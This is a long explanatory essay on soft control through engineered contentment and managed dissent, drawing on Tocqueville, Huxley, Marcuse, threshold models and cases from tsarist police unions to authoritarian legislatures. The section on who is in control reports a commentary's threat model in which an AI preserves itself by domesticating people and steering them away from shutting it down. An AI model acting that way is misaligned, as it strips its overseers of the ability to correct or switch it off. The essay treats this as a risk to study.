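# Engineered contentment and managed dissent: could AI be used to control people without force?

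## What do engineered contentment and managed dissent mean?

Soft control means keeping people from effective resistance mainly by satisfying, distracting or redirecting them, with force in reserve or absent. Some writers fear that artificial intelligence will make soft control so effective that those in power never again face opposition that could remove them or change their course. This fear has no settled name, though scholars discuss parts of it as soft despotism or co-optation. "Soft control" is a plain description that covers both keeping people comfortable and steering their protest.

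In an invented town, the council has approved a waste incinerator beside the primary school, and most residents object. The council could have the police jail the organisers, which is violent repression and works by making people afraid of what will happen if they act. It could forbid the local paper to mention the incinerator, which is censorship, or read residents' messages to learn who is planning what, which is surveillance. In each case, the residents still want to stop the incinerator, but the council has made it harder or more dangerous to try.

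Suppose instead that the council cuts every household's heating bill, opens a free swimming pool and puts on a summer of concerts. The incinerator goes up as planned, and by autumn few people mention it. This is engineered contentment, soft control that removes the wish to resist through comfort, entertainment or shaped preferences. Or suppose the council leaves the bills alone and opens a complaints forum. Residents elect its chair, the council publishes its minutes and an official answers every letter, but the forum cannot delay or alter the permit. This is managed dissent, soft control that lets people oppose, but only in forms that cannot threaten the controller. The controller is whoever or whatever benefits from the absence of resistance and can shape it, in this case the council.

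The forum is a sanctioned channel, a permitted outlet for complaint or opposition, like an official union, a licensed party or a petition office. Co-optation means drawing opponents into an institution by giving them positions, benefits or a limited say, as the council would do if it gave its loudest critic a paid seat on the forum. A sanctioned channel can also be genuine, and a forum with the power to stop the incinerator would be part of ordinary local democracy.

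These categories are less distinct than the example of the town suggests. Cheap heating might be fair compensation that fully informed residents would accept, or residents might have lowered their wishes to match what was on offer, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. Surveillance can support soft control by showing the council whom to appease first, and the threat of jail remains during the concerts. The distinction depends on which method contributes most to the council's control.

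### Tocqueville, Huxley and Marcuse

In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville asked what kind of despotism a democratic people had to fear. He wrote that Roman emperors were violent but left most of daily life alone, whereas a democratic despotism would be milder and reach much further. He pictured citizens absorbed in small pleasures and strangers to one another, and above them a power that meets their needs, arranges their amusements and manages their affairs, and so keeps them children. Their will is "softened, bent, and guided". Elections go on, but people leave their dependence "just long enough to select their master" and then return to it. Later readers call this soft despotism, though Tocqueville thought "despotism" and "tyranny" were the wrong words and could not find a better one.

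Tocqueville thought this kind of control works through disuse. People who never run their own small affairs lose the ability to think and act for themselves, and eventually they choose their rulers badly too. But he did not expect the arrangement to last. He called a state with elections at the top and close administration of everything below a "short-lived monster", and thought the nation would tire of it and either build freer institutions or submit to a single master. He also thought it would be hindered by voluntary associations, independent courts and above all a free press, through which an isolated person could still call on everyone else for help.

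Tocqueville's despotism grows out of equality and the habits that go with it, whereas the rulers in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) manufacture contentment on purpose, by conditioning children, teaching them in their sleep and supplying a pleasant drug. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley argued that government by clubs and firing squads is inefficient, and that a really efficient totalitarian state would rule people "who do not have to be coerced, because they love their servitude". Such a state would first need economic security. It would then need better techniques of suggestion, a more pleasurable and less harmful substitute for alcohol and narcotics, a science of human differences that would put each person in a suitable job, and, in the long run, a system of eugenics. Huxley thought job placement mattered politically because people in unsuitable jobs have dangerous thoughts and spread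 them to others.

In *Brave New World Revisited*, Huxley (1958) argued that such methods would win out because rewarding wanted behaviour controls people better in the long run than punishing unwanted behaviour. He thought elections, parliaments and supreme courts could all survive as "quaint old forms" while an oligarchy ran things. He based the claim about rewards on research on animal and human behaviour, not on a comparison of governments, and his political forecasts call for some caution. He thought it "a pretty safe bet" that within twenty years every overpopulated, underdeveloped country would be under totalitarian rule, but in 1977 voters in India, one such country, removed their government in a free election.

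He also thought this kind of control could fail, because people who trade freedom for comfort want their freedom back when rations are cut. Even the indifferent young people of the 1950s, he conceded, might grow up to fight for it. He thought rulers would be safe only if they could always keep people supplied and had developed a science of shaping minds. He was still warning that people could be conditioned to enjoy their servitude in *The Ultimate Revolution* (1962), a lecture at Berkeley.

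The people in these accounts have mostly stopped objecting, but Herbert Marcuse's *Repressive Tolerance* (1965) is about people who do object, and whose objections help the other side. Marcuse, a German-American philosopher of the Left, was writing about rich democracies, where government tolerates opposition "within the framework determined by the constituted authorities". He argued that in such a society, voting, writing to a senator or joining a demonstration that has renounced force in advance strengthens the system, because it serves as evidence of liberties that have lost their effect. On this view, the forum helps the town council more than silence would, because the council can cite the minutes as proof that it listens.

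Marcuse thought a debate could be settled before it began without anyone plotting it. When a magazine prints a favourable and a critical report on the FBI side by side, its editors are being honestly fair, but the favourable report will probably win because readers have already formed a favourable image of the bureau in the "normal course of events".

But almost any peaceful protest fits his description. If a permitted march is evidence that the system absorbs dissent, and a banned march is evidence that it represses dissent, no observation could count against him. He did hold that these liberties remain a precondition for real opposition, and he treated India's mass passive resistance and the general strike as different in kind, because refusal on that scale disrupts economic life or threatens to. A reader can accept much of his diagnosis without accepting his remedy, which was to withdraw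 tolerance from movements of the Right, in speech as well as in action, and extend it to the Left. Somebody would then have to decide which movements deserve tolerance, and he conceded that very few people in a thoroughly indoctrinated society would be qualified to do so.

### Why discontented people may still do nothing

Marcuse's exception for the general strike depends on mass participation, which is hard to achieve even when nearly everyone is angry. A strike or a mass refusal to pay tax is collective action, so it succeeds only if many people take part, and anyone who acts first and alone suffers the consequences without achieving anything.

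The American sociologist Mark Granovetter made this into a simple model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Thresholds differ for practical as well as political reasons. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, because they have more to lose.

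His main example was a riot, but the same reasoning applies equally well to the town. Suppose 100 residents are considering withholding their local taxes until the council drops the incinerator. One has a threshold of 0 and will refuse to pay whatever the others do. The other 99 have thresholds from 1 to 99, one each. The first refusal brings in the resident with threshold 1, those two bring in the resident with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have joined.

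Now suppose one resident's threshold changes. The resident with threshold 1 has accepted a seat on the complaints forum and now wants to see two others refuse to pay first. When the instigator refuses, nobody is willing to join a lone striker, so the tax strike ends with one person, although the town's average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51.

The general rule is short. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share acting at time t. Then

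r(t + 1) = F[r(t)],

and the process stops when it reaches a level r at which F(r) = r. In the first version of the town that happens at 100 percent. In the second it happens at 1 percent, because only one resident has a threshold of 1 or below.

Granovetter concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A journalist would describe one town as radicals and the other as solid citizens with a crank among them, though the towns differ by only one resident. A controller could take advantage of this. Engineered contentment takes a lot of effort because it raises thresholds across a whole population, but co-optation can keep people just as quiet by raising the right person's threshold, even if the other 99 feel the same as before.

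That economy may not survive in a large population. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Michael Macy and Anna Evtushenko of Cornell University (2020) kept Granovetter's set-up but let people sometimes join before reaching their threshold or hold back after passing it, with an average error rate of about 3 percent. They drew groups of 100 at random from a population with an average threshold of 25. When people followed their thresholds strictly, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With the errors, the groups converged on full participation within 25 rounds, and groups of 1,000 did so within 10, because a few people acting out of turn bridged the gaps between thresholds. Outcomes in groups of ten remained unpredictable.

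Buying off a key person should therefore work better in a small workplace than against a nation, where a controller would have to reduce general discontent. This is still theory, because Granovetter did not test his model on real events, and Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations.

In both models, people see correctly how many others are acting, but they may be badly wrong about how many agree with them. The economist Timur Kuran calls it "preference falsification" when people hide their real views under social pressure and express different ones in public. Suppose 70 of the 100 residents loathe the incinerator but tell their neighbours that they have no strong opinion. Each of them hears mostly indifference, concludes that the town has accepted the incinerator, and so keeps quiet. Macy and Evtushenko list preference falsification among scholars' explanations for why the revolution in Iran and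 the collapse of the Soviet Union were so surprising.

A complaints forum could help or hinder a tax strike. Published minutes would show residents how many of their neighbours agree with them, which is information a strike needs. A shrewder council would answer each complaint by private letter. But the council cannot tell whether a town is quiet because residents are contented, because they are frightened, or because too few would strike early to bring in the others. Researchers studying whether soft control works face the same difficulty, so a quiet population is weak evidence by itself that it does.

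### Who or what is in control

The council in the example is aware of what it is doing. Writers on soft control have at least four different situations in mind, and an argument about one often does not hold for another.

The controller is a state in both Huxley's 1946 foreword and Tocqueville, where the citizens elect it. A state can fall back on police, and it works through laws, budgets and orders that opponents may later be able to find.

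The controller could also be a company. Suppose the firm behind the incinerator sells the town cheap heat and owns the app where residents read local news. It cannot jail anyone, but it strongly influences what residents hear and what they would lose by opposing it. In 1958, Huxley included both commercial and political organisations among those developing ways to manipulate the public in the interest of a minority.

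An AI system would be the controller if the council had handed it the town's services and it steered residents away from demanding that it be switched off. *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, a commentary from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre in the United States, argues that "human domestication" of this sort is more likely than human extinction. According to the commentary, an AI trying to keep existing would need people to pay the server bills and repair the cables, and an attempt to wipe them out would bring sabotage and guerrilla war. The AI would do better to find human partners and reward them. This argument depends heavily on the AI's need for human upkeep, and it weakens to the extent that robots can do the repairs.

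There may also be nobody in control. Suppose the local paper has closed for lack of advertising, residents' video feeds show whatever holds their attention longest, and council staff earn bonuses for high satisfaction scores. These incentives keep the protest from forming, though no one decided to prevent it. Marcuse's normal course of events works this way. Huxley's "impersonal forces" do too, in part, although he thought organisations were consciously speeding them up. The Mercatus Center commentary compares the situation to urban motorways, which damaged neighbourhoods and which cities now struggle to remove because so many people depend on them. Some people benefit from such a system, but strictly speaking no one controls it, so removing a culprit can't fix it.

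Current writers also divide along these lines. In *Techno-Capitalism and the Perfect Dictatorship*, the philosopher Kohei Saito blames the owners of technology companies. He writes that dictators once had to display their power, which drew condemnation and revolution. Tech elites can collect data on everyone and guide what people do and want while preserving the appearance of free will, so smoothly that "there are no points of resistance". He offers no measurements to support this. Other writers describe outcomes that don't require anyone to intend harm. Some write of gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over economy, culture and state as AI replaces human participation. Others, including the philosopher Toby Ord, write of a "desired dystopia", a bad future that people want. The common fear is that AI could provide enough knowledge of each person, and enough ways to please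 and answer them, that opposition either never forms or is diverted to where it has no effect. They also fear that this arrangement, unlike Tocqueville's monster, might last.

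## How have governments and organisations managed their opponents before?

Long before anyone could automate the work, rulers used paid organisers, rented halls and police files to try to manage their opponents. Six well-documented cases range from trade unions run by the Russian secret police to the friendly treatment of doubters in the White House. In the Russian and Brazilian cases, the controller was a state that did not allow free elections, while in the two American cases it was part of an elected government.

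### Police unions in tsarist Russia

At the start of the twentieth century, Russian law banned independent workers' organisations, and striking could mean eight months in jail. Sergei Zubatov, who ran the Moscow office of the Okhrana, the tsar's secret police, thought that repression alone would not keep workers away from the revolutionaries. Mignon and Gaido recount in *La burocracia sindical en la primera revolución rusa* that he told his superiors in 1898 that radical intellectuals could not beat the government without the workers, even with explosives. The police could simply arrest a revolutionary who preached pure socialism, he argued, but once the revolutionary took up workers' everyday grievances, the state had to deal with those grievances too. Zubatov wanted the police to keep jailing agitators while taking over the workers' economic demands themselves.

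Zubatov's mutual aid society for Moscow metalworkers held its first meeting in May 1901. The Okhrana paid the society's officers a monthly stipend. The president, Mikhail Afanasiev, was a worker whom Zubatov had arrested in a round-up of Social Democrats, the Russian Marxists, and recruited as an agent. Members could hear university professors lecture, visit museums and take their problems to a legal advice office. A council of 17 workers represented them, but the police chose its members and it met in the local Okhrana office. The society could not publish a newspaper.

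The society also gave members some practical help. Workers sent complaints about pay cuts and long hours to Dmitri Trepov, the Moscow police chief, and he pressed employers to obey the labour laws. In Minsk, where Zubatov backed a similar organisation for Jewish workers, a gendarme colonel made employers respect the legal twelve-hour day for metalworking artisans who had been working fourteen hours. When the Moscow silk manufacturer Jules Goujon sacked 660 strikers in early 1902, the Okhrana contributed to their strike fund.

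For a time this worked well. In February 1902, while students were agitating against the government, about 50,000 people demonstrated in Moscow in support of the monarchy. A Social Democratic organiser had already admitted that his party could not cope with "police socialism" in the city, and another revolutionary reported that autumn that the movement in Minsk had been badly damaged. Neither had any reason to flatter Zubatov. But the police had also wrecked the Moscow Social Democrats with mass arrests several years earlier, so force was partly responsible for the success.

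Employers bore much of the cost of these concessions and fought back. Goujon brought in the French ambassador, and Moscow's industrialists petitioned the finance minister, Sergei Witte, who already thought the police were usurping his factory inspectors' role. By the summer of 1903 Trepov had changed course. When workers at a furniture factory struck for a ten-hour day, he told the police union to oppose them. At the Bromlei machine works he threatened strikers with exile from Moscow, and the government sent in troops. Mignon and Gaido write that workers lost interest in the unions once the police stopped supporting their demands.

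In Odessa, a Black Sea port, the organisation's growth caused trouble. It had 2,000 members by April 1903 and 6,000 at its peak, and many workers took its leader, Shaevich, for an envoy of the tsar. That July, strikes spread to the city from the railways. Shaevich advised the strikers to go back to work and lost his standing with them, and on 16 and 17 July a crowd that no organisation led controlled the city. The authorities sent in soldiers and Cossacks, dissolved the organisation and deported Shaevich to Siberia. A month later the interior minister dismissed Zubatov. The strikes also spread through Kiev, Baku and Tiflis, so the police-backed union was hardly the whole cause, though it had given Odessa's workers months of practice in running strikes.

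The idea survived in St Petersburg under Georgy Gapon, a young priest whom Zubatov had trained. Gapon kept the loyal tone but wanted his Assembly of Russian workers to be financially independent of the police, though he still accepted some of their money. The Okhrana gave him 360 roubles in 1904 and described the Assembly as a desirable social force. The city governor attended the openings of new branches and usually donated money. Police agents sat in the meetings and wrote detailed reports.

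They did not know that in March 1904 Gapon had sworn four associates to secrecy and shown them a programme calling for free speech, the right to strike, an eight-hour day and ministers answerable to the people. A month later, at the Assembly's official opening, the audience sang "God Save the Tsar" three times.

Over the following months Russia lost battle after battle in its war with Japan, liberals began to demand reform in public, and the Assembly grew to twelve branches. At the end of the year four of its members lost their jobs at the Putilov works, a factory with 12,000 workers, and the manager refused to accept that the Assembly could speak for them. A strike followed. On 9 January 1905, by the old Russian calendar, Gapon led a march to the Winter Palace with a petition for the tsar. Soldiers opened fire and killed more than a hundred people even by the official count. This was Bloody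 Sunday, which began the revolution of 1905. The government partially legalised trade unions in 1906.

Vladimir Lenin had expected legal unions to turn against their sponsors. In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902), he warned that the police used open meetings to pick out the "fiery ones", but he thought legalisation would help the revolutionaries in the long run because it would interest even the most backward workers in social and political questions. "Keep at it, gentlemen, do your best!" he told Zubatov and his allies. The legal unions did move towards opposition, as he had expected, but his party had little to do with it. The Social Democrats mostly shunned the Assembly, and a street demonstration they called in the capital in November 1904 failed completely.

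### Operation Trust

The Soviet security service set up a fake conspiracy for its enemies to join, whereas Zubatov had offered workers a legal alternative to conspiracy. From 1921 to 1927 the Cheka and its successors ran an underground organisation called the Monarchist Union of Central Russia behind a front company, the Moscow Municipal Credit Association. The operation is known as the Trust. The organisation's public face was Alexander Yakushev, a tsarist official who had gone to work for the Soviet foreign trade commissariat and whom the police had arrested and recruited.

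The Trust mainly deceived Russian monarchists in exile and the foreign intelligence services that dealt with them. It gave them couriers, apparently safe routes across the border and news that a resistance movement was growing inside Russia. In return, its envoys asked them to be patient, arguing that bombings and raids would only endanger a network that was preparing to bring down the regime from inside. Exiles who believed this had a good reason to do nothing, and anyone in Russia who contacted the network had identified himself to the police.

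To make the deception convincing, the service let Vasily Shulgin, a well-known monarchist, secretly tour Kiev, Moscow and Leningrad in the winter of 1925–26 and return home. He wrote a book about the trip. In September 1925 a Soviet border guard posing as a sympathiser helped Sidney Reilly, a British agent, across the Finnish frontier. The police arrested Reilly and later shot him. The year before, they had captured Boris Savinkov, an anti-Bolshevik terrorist, through a parallel operation that used another invented group.

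The Trust ended in the spring of 1927, when Eduard Opperput, one of its senior agents, fled to Finland and exposed it.

The Trust is a borderline case of "soft control" because it involved arrests and executions. But Soviet police mostly could not reach the exiles in Paris and Helsinki, so the service had to rely heavily on persuasion there.

### Permitted parties in Brazil and Russia

Brazil's generals took power in 1964, abolished the existing parties in 1965 and allowed two new ones. ARENA supported the government, and the Brazilian Democratic Movement (MDB) was the permitted opposition. Brazilians joked that they were the party of "yes" and the party of "yes, sir". Politicians from the old parties who had survived the regime's purges ran the MDB. It gave them seats, a public platform and a legal way to stay in politics, and provided the generals with a parliament that had an opposition.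 The MDB could not take power, because the armed forces controlled the choice of president and could close Congress or expel its members. After the party did very badly in the 1970 election, when many Brazilians spoiled their ballots or left them blank, some of its leaders wanted to dissolve it.

In 1974, with the economic boom fading and the opposition freer to campaign on television, voters began to use the MDB to oppose the government. It won 16 of the 22 Senate seats at stake. The generals responded by restricting campaign broadcasts and ending direct elections for a third of the Senate. In 1979 they dissolved both parties and allowed new ones, partly to split the opposition, but the MDB re-formed as the PMDB. In the 1982 election for the lower house it took 43.0 percent of the vote against 43.2 percent for the government's party, and the opposition parties together won 244 of the 479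 seats. In January 1985 an electoral college that the regime had designed to keep the presidency with its allies chose Tancredo Neves of the PMDB. He died before taking office, but military rule still ended.

The party became a real opposition, but it took almost twenty years. During that time the generals also passed an amnesty that covered their own agents. Allowing a channel for opposition hadn't failed completely from the generals' point of view, because it let them retire safely.

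In Russia under Vladimir Putin, the "systemic opposition" consists of parties that the authorities allow to register, stand for election and sit in parliament, chiefly the Communists, the nationalist Liberal Democratic Party and A Just Russia. Career politicians run them and get seats, state funding and airtime. They criticise ministers and prices but do not seriously try to take the presidency from Putin. The authorities kept the anti-corruption campaigner Alexei Navalny outside this system by refusing to register his party and barring him from the 2018 presidential election. Voters who dislike the government can therefore vote for other parties, but those parties are unlikely to replace it.

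Russian voters have occasionally used the permitted opposition parties against the Kremlin. In 2018 Sergei Furgal, a Liberal Democrat who had hardly campaigned, beat the Kremlin's governor in Khabarovsk, in the far east, with about 70 percent of the run-off vote. When police arrested him in 2020 on old murder allegations, tens of thousands of people marched. Navalny's "smart voting" scheme told people to back whichever candidate had the best chance against the ruling party, however tame that candidate was, and in 2019 the permitted parties won 20 of the 45 seats on Moscow's city council. The state then resorted to force. A court sentenced Furgal to 22 years, and Navalny died in an Arctic prison in 2024. The permitted parties still exist, and their leaders backed the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

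Some academics use the term "managed nationalism" for a looser arrangement with the Russian far right. After mass protests overturned a rigged election in Ukraine in 2004, people around the Kremlin worried about something similar at home, and a pro-Putin youth movement soon began recruiting skinheads. Later in the decade, officials favoured a neo-Nazi group called Russian Image. The group appeared in televised discussions with members of the government, met a member of parliament and held a concert in Bolotnaya Square in central Moscow. It gave militant nationalists a group to join that was not hostile to the Kremlin, while Navalny was trying to bring nationalists and liberals together.

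In 2009 police arrested a founder of Russian Image for murdering a human rights lawyer, Stanislav Markelov, and a journalist, Anastasia Baburova, and the group dissolved. Its leader, Ilya Goryachev, fled to Serbia, which sent him back, and in 2015 a court jailed him for life. Documents from his trial showed direct links between the group and the presidential administration. The state had tried to use violent people and had partly lost control of the violence, but it kept using the method. Far-right militants, including former members of Russian Image, went to fight on the Russian side in eastern Ukraine.

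### Co-optation in American government

Democratic governments have absorbed opponents too, sometimes by conceding more than they intended. Philip Selznick's sociological study *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes one such case. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency founded in 1933, built dams, sold electricity and promoted better farming across several southern states. Private power companies were fighting it in the courts, and it could not risk making an enemy of the region's farm establishment as well. Its leaders said they wanted to work through local institutions, and they handed much of the farming programme to the state agricultural colleges and their county agents.

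Those officials already had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, the main lobby for better-off farmers. The officials got federal money and fertiliser to distribute, and a large say in policy. The TVA got allies who would defend it, and a powerful group that might have organised against it had no reason to.

Selznick distinguished between formal co-optation, in which an organisation shares the appearance of authority, as with the local committees that helped run the TVA's programmes, and informal co-optation, in which it yields actual power to a group strong enough to hurt it. The deal with the farm colleges was informal. The TVA survived, but the allies it had brought in for protection changed its aims. It retreated from its policy of keeping wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned, because its new allies wanted the land in private hands. It also sided with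 the colleges against other federal agencies that were trying to conserve soil and help poor farmers. Black farmers and black agricultural colleges got little out of the programme.

In the earlier example, this would be like giving the forum seat to the owner of the town's largest employer instead of to a lone critic. He might drop his objection to the incinerator, but the council would soon need his approval for other things.

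The critics inside Lyndon Johnson's administration had much less to bargain with. James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department from 1961 to 1964 and then on the National Security Council staff (Overseas Press Club of America). After he left, he wrote *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968), in which he asked why a government with so many doubters had kept escalating the war. Part of his answer was what he called the "domestication of dissenters". His boss introduced him as his "favorite dove", and Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed it.

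George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. Before each escalation, his colleagues invited him to make his case, and then the escalation went ahead. Thomson supposed that Ball felt good for having fought for what was right, and that the others felt good for having given the other side a full hearing. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". No one had to plot any of this, and Thomson thought it absurd to suggest that the men in charge had intended a tragedy.

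He also described an "effectiveness" trap, in which an official keeps quiet on one issue so that people will listen to him on the next, and doesn't resign for fear of losing his influence. The White House also used officials who had doubts to reassure the public. A colleague who privately opposed the policy spent three quarters of his time drafting replies to critics and receiving delegations of Quakers, academics and housewives, because a man with doubts was good at calming others who had them. Thomson himself had to write a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and tried unsuccessfully to have a question mark added to the title.

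The economist Albert Hirschman took up this account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about when people leave a failing organisation and when they stay and complain. He argued that an official dissenter becomes predictable, so his colleagues can discount his objections before he makes them. Threatening to resign would give his objections weight, but an official who thinks he is preventing something worse can always find a reason to stay, and that reason seems stronger to him as the policy gets worse.

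Thomson's article is one insider's recollection, and he had an interest in explaining why he and his friends had achieved so little. He conceded that things might have gone wrong faster if Ball had kept quiet. Ball left in the autumn of 1966, while the war was still growing.

### Loyal staff and real concessions

A channel attracts opponents only if someone they trust runs it, and such people tend to have convictions of their own. Zubatov recruited former revolutionaries because a career policeman would have had trouble winning over workers. Some of them changed sides again. Grigory Gershuni, whom Zubatov had released believing he would cooperate, went home to Minsk and denounced the scheme. Alexander Chemeriskii helped found the police-backed Jewish workers' party there, but when it collapsed he rejoined its socialist rival, the Bund, and rose to its central committee. Opperput could destroy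 the Trust by himself because he knew how it worked. A more convincing organiser could usually do more damage by defecting, a risk that software might not pose in the same form.

From this point of view Ball was close to ideal, because he believed what he said, his colleagues respected him, and he did not take his case to the public while in office.

The channels also differed in how much their sponsors had to give participants. A factory worker knows by the end of the week whether his hours have got shorter, so the police unions had to deliver some improvements, and members gradually left when the improvements stopped. Sponsorship alone attracted few members at the Putilov works, where the manager gave a rival to Gapon's Assembly 500 roubles and the use of the company theatre, but only about 250 employees had joined by the end of 1904. An exile in Paris had no similar way to check the Trust's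 claims about secret cells in Moscow, so a guided tour could be enough to convince him. Ball could see that people were listening to him but couldn't know what they would have done if he had said nothing. If these cases are typical, managed dissent requires the least from its sponsors where participants can't easily check what it has achieved.

Sponsors also like to make concessions that burden other people, who then become opponents. Moscow's employers had a minister on their side and helped turn the government against Zubatov. The conservationists and poor farmers who lost out in the Tennessee Valley had less influence.

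### When a channel escapes its sponsor

The police unions and the Brazilian MDB provided large numbers of people with leaders, places to meet and practice in acting together. They also let members see how many others shared their complaints. None of this threatened the sponsors while members wanted only what the sponsors were willing to provide. But when Russia began losing a war, and later when Brazil's economy slowed, people who wanted more already had an organisation they could use.

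Close surveillance did not prevent this. The agents in Gapon's meetings were probably right to report that the members were loyal. Most of the marchers on Bloody Sunday still hoped that the tsar would help them, and many carried icons and his portrait. The police had a fair idea of what members thought in June 1904, but this did little to help them predict what members would do after a fortress fell, four workers were dismissed and a strike began.

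Neither the Trust nor the White House's devil's advocate became a mass movement. Both involved few people and gave them no way to reach a wider public. This suggests a trade-off, in which a channel large enough to absorb a whole movement's discontent is also large enough to become a movement itself, but six cases are too few to establish it. The TVA lost control in a different way, with its partners staying in the arrangement because it had given them what they wanted.

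### Why the record is misleading

These cases may make soft control look clumsier than it is. The Trust became famous after Opperput talked, the Kremlin's links with Russian Image came out at a murder trial, and Thomson could describe the White House freely because he had left it. Historians can hardly miss a massacre like the one outside the Winter Palace, but they may find no trace of soft control if nobody defects, goes on trial or writes an article.

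If failures are more likely than successes to become known, the historical record will overstate how often secretly managed organisations fail. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments have run 100 such organisations, of which 90 succeeded and 10 failed. If historians learn of 9 of the failures and only 6 of the successes, then 9 of the 15 known cases, or 60 percent, will be failures, even though the true failure rate is 10 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, and they can't be worked out from the known cases alone.

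Filling the gap with imagined successes would be a mistake, though. Political rivals readily accuse each other of working for the police, and sometimes they are wrong. Secret services also like to publicise their successes. Soviet television turned the Trust into a drama series in 1967, and a service celebrating its own cleverness is not a neutral source on how much it achieved. If an opposition group seems ineffective, that is not evidence that someone is running it.

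The bias is weaker for channels that operate in the open. The MDB's existence was public, whether or not it ever threatened the generals. Researchers can list every legislature or regional assembly with permitted opposition parties, including those where nothing memorable happened, and statistical studies of co-optation try to do this.

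## Does permitted dissent keep rulers in power?

Permitted dissent might help a ruler in three ways, and writers often call all of them a "safety valve". First, people who have complained might feel better and take no further action. Second, complaints show the ruler who is angry, and why, in time to respond. Third, permission can divide the opposition, since an opponent with a seat or a permit has something to lose by joining opponents who have neither.

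In the town with the incinerator, the forum might calm the residents who speak at it (venting), show the council which streets to compensate (information), or give the forum's chair a reason to stay out of the tax strike (division). Only venting depends on residents feeling better after they speak. There is reasonable evidence for information and division, but much less for venting. Most of this evidence measures something other than whether rulers stay in office.

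### Venting

Safety-valve theory is the claim that letting people vent discontent makes the existing order more stable. The anthropologist Max Gluckman gave it a well-known form in *Rituals of Rebellion in South-East Africa* (1954). Once a year, Zulu women put on men's clothes, herded the cattle they normally had to avoid and sang obscene songs. At a Swazi royal ceremony, the king's subjects sang that his people hated him. Gluckman argued that acting out these conflicts strengthened the social order, but only because nobody questioned it. A Swazi rebel might want to replace the king but not to abolish the kingship. This severely limits the theory, because many modern opponents want to change the system.

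In *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956), the American sociologist Lewis Coser argued that open conflict with whoever caused a grievance can lead to a settlement, whereas safety valves release hostility without changing its cause. A worker who argues with the boss may get a rise, but laughing at a comedian's jokes about bosses relieves the worker's anger without changing his pay. Coser thought rigid societies needed such outlets most, but that the outlets also reduced the pressure for reform, so tension could build up and eventually explode.

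Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838, called the slaves' Christmas holidays "conductors, or safety-valves, to carry off the rebellious spirit of enslaved humanity" in his *Narrative* (1845). But Jamaica's largest slave revolt broke out during the Christmas holidays of 1831.

The political scientist James Scott made the general case against the theory in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). He argued that what powerless people say among themselves, in jokes, songs and festivals, is "a condition of practical resistance rather than a substitute for it". They learn that others share their anger, and they practise expressing it. Church and town authorities in Europe repeatedly tried to restrict carnival, and Scott thought they would have encouraged it if it protected the powerful. In 1580, craftsmen in the French town of Romans used carnival to threaten the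 rich over taxes, and the rich had the craftsmen's leader killed.

Rulers can be wrong about what protects them, though, and historians remember one carnival that ended in killing better than hundreds that ended peacefully. A bigger problem for the theory that permitted dissent relieves anger comes from psychology. In *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?*, Brad Bushman (2002) gave 600 American students harsh criticism of an essay they had written. Those who then hit a punching bag while thinking about their critic ended up angrier than those who sat quietly. This result counts against the idea that expressing anger is enough to reduce it, although hitting a bag is not much like signing a petition.

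### Legislatures in dictatorships

Gandhi and Przeworski (2007), in *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats*, studied how long dictators lasted, using data on 139 countries from 1946 to 1996, or 3,518 years of authoritarian rule in total. They argue that a legislature lets a ruler hear demands without treating them as resistance, and offer policy concessions in exchange for support. King Hussein of Jordan, for example, let the Muslim Brotherhood influence education and social policy in return for its cooperation. A deal like this provides information and divides the opposition, and it doesn't depend on letting people vent.

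Simply comparing dictators with and without parliaments would be misleading, because a ruler with strong opponents has more reason to open a parliament and is also more likely to fall. Gandhi and Przeworski therefore first estimated whether each ruler's situation called for no parties, one or several in the legislature. They expected more parties under civilians than under generals or kings, who already have an army or a court to help them rule, and fewer in countries that depend on mineral exports. They also accounted for the parties a ruler had inherited, how often earlier leaders had fallen, and how many other countries were democracies.

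They then compared this prediction with what each ruler actually had. Among 354 rulers who had left office alive, those with at least as many parties as predicted had lasted 8.4 years on average, and those with fewer had lasted 3.3. The full breakdown gives average years in office, with the number of rulers in brackets:

| What the ruler had | Prediction: no parties | Prediction: one party | Prediction: several parties |
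|---|---|---|---|
| No parties | 6.3 (47) | 3.6 (57) | 1.9 (22) |
| One party | 10.1 (59) | 9.1 (32) | one ruler only |
| Several parties | 10.1 (16) | 8.8 (91) | 5.3 (29) |

The gap is large, but reverse causation may explain part of it. Suppose a general closes parliament after a coup and falls eighteen months later, before he can open a new one. He would count as a ruler who had too few parties and fell early, although his early fall is why he had no parliament.

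The figures are also weaker evidence about permitted opposition than about parties in general. Where the model predicted one party, rulers who allowed only their own lasted about as long as rulers who allowed several. These results give a dictator little reason to legalise his opponents if he can run a single party instead. Gandhi and Przeworski could not determine why single parties do so well. Such a party can hand out concessions, but it can also monitor people and settle disputes among the elite.

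Ezrow and Frantz (2011), in *State Institutions and the Survival of Dictatorships*, extend the finding from individual rulers to whole regimes. They report that dictatorships with parties and legislatures also cope better when one leader replaces another. In Boix and Svolik's (2009) model, institutions stabilise a dictatorship only while the ruler's allies can credibly threaten to rebel, and a ruler who becomes much stronger than his allies will abandon the institutions. A working parliament may therefore exist partly because the ruler has to share power.

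### Posts and permits in Russia

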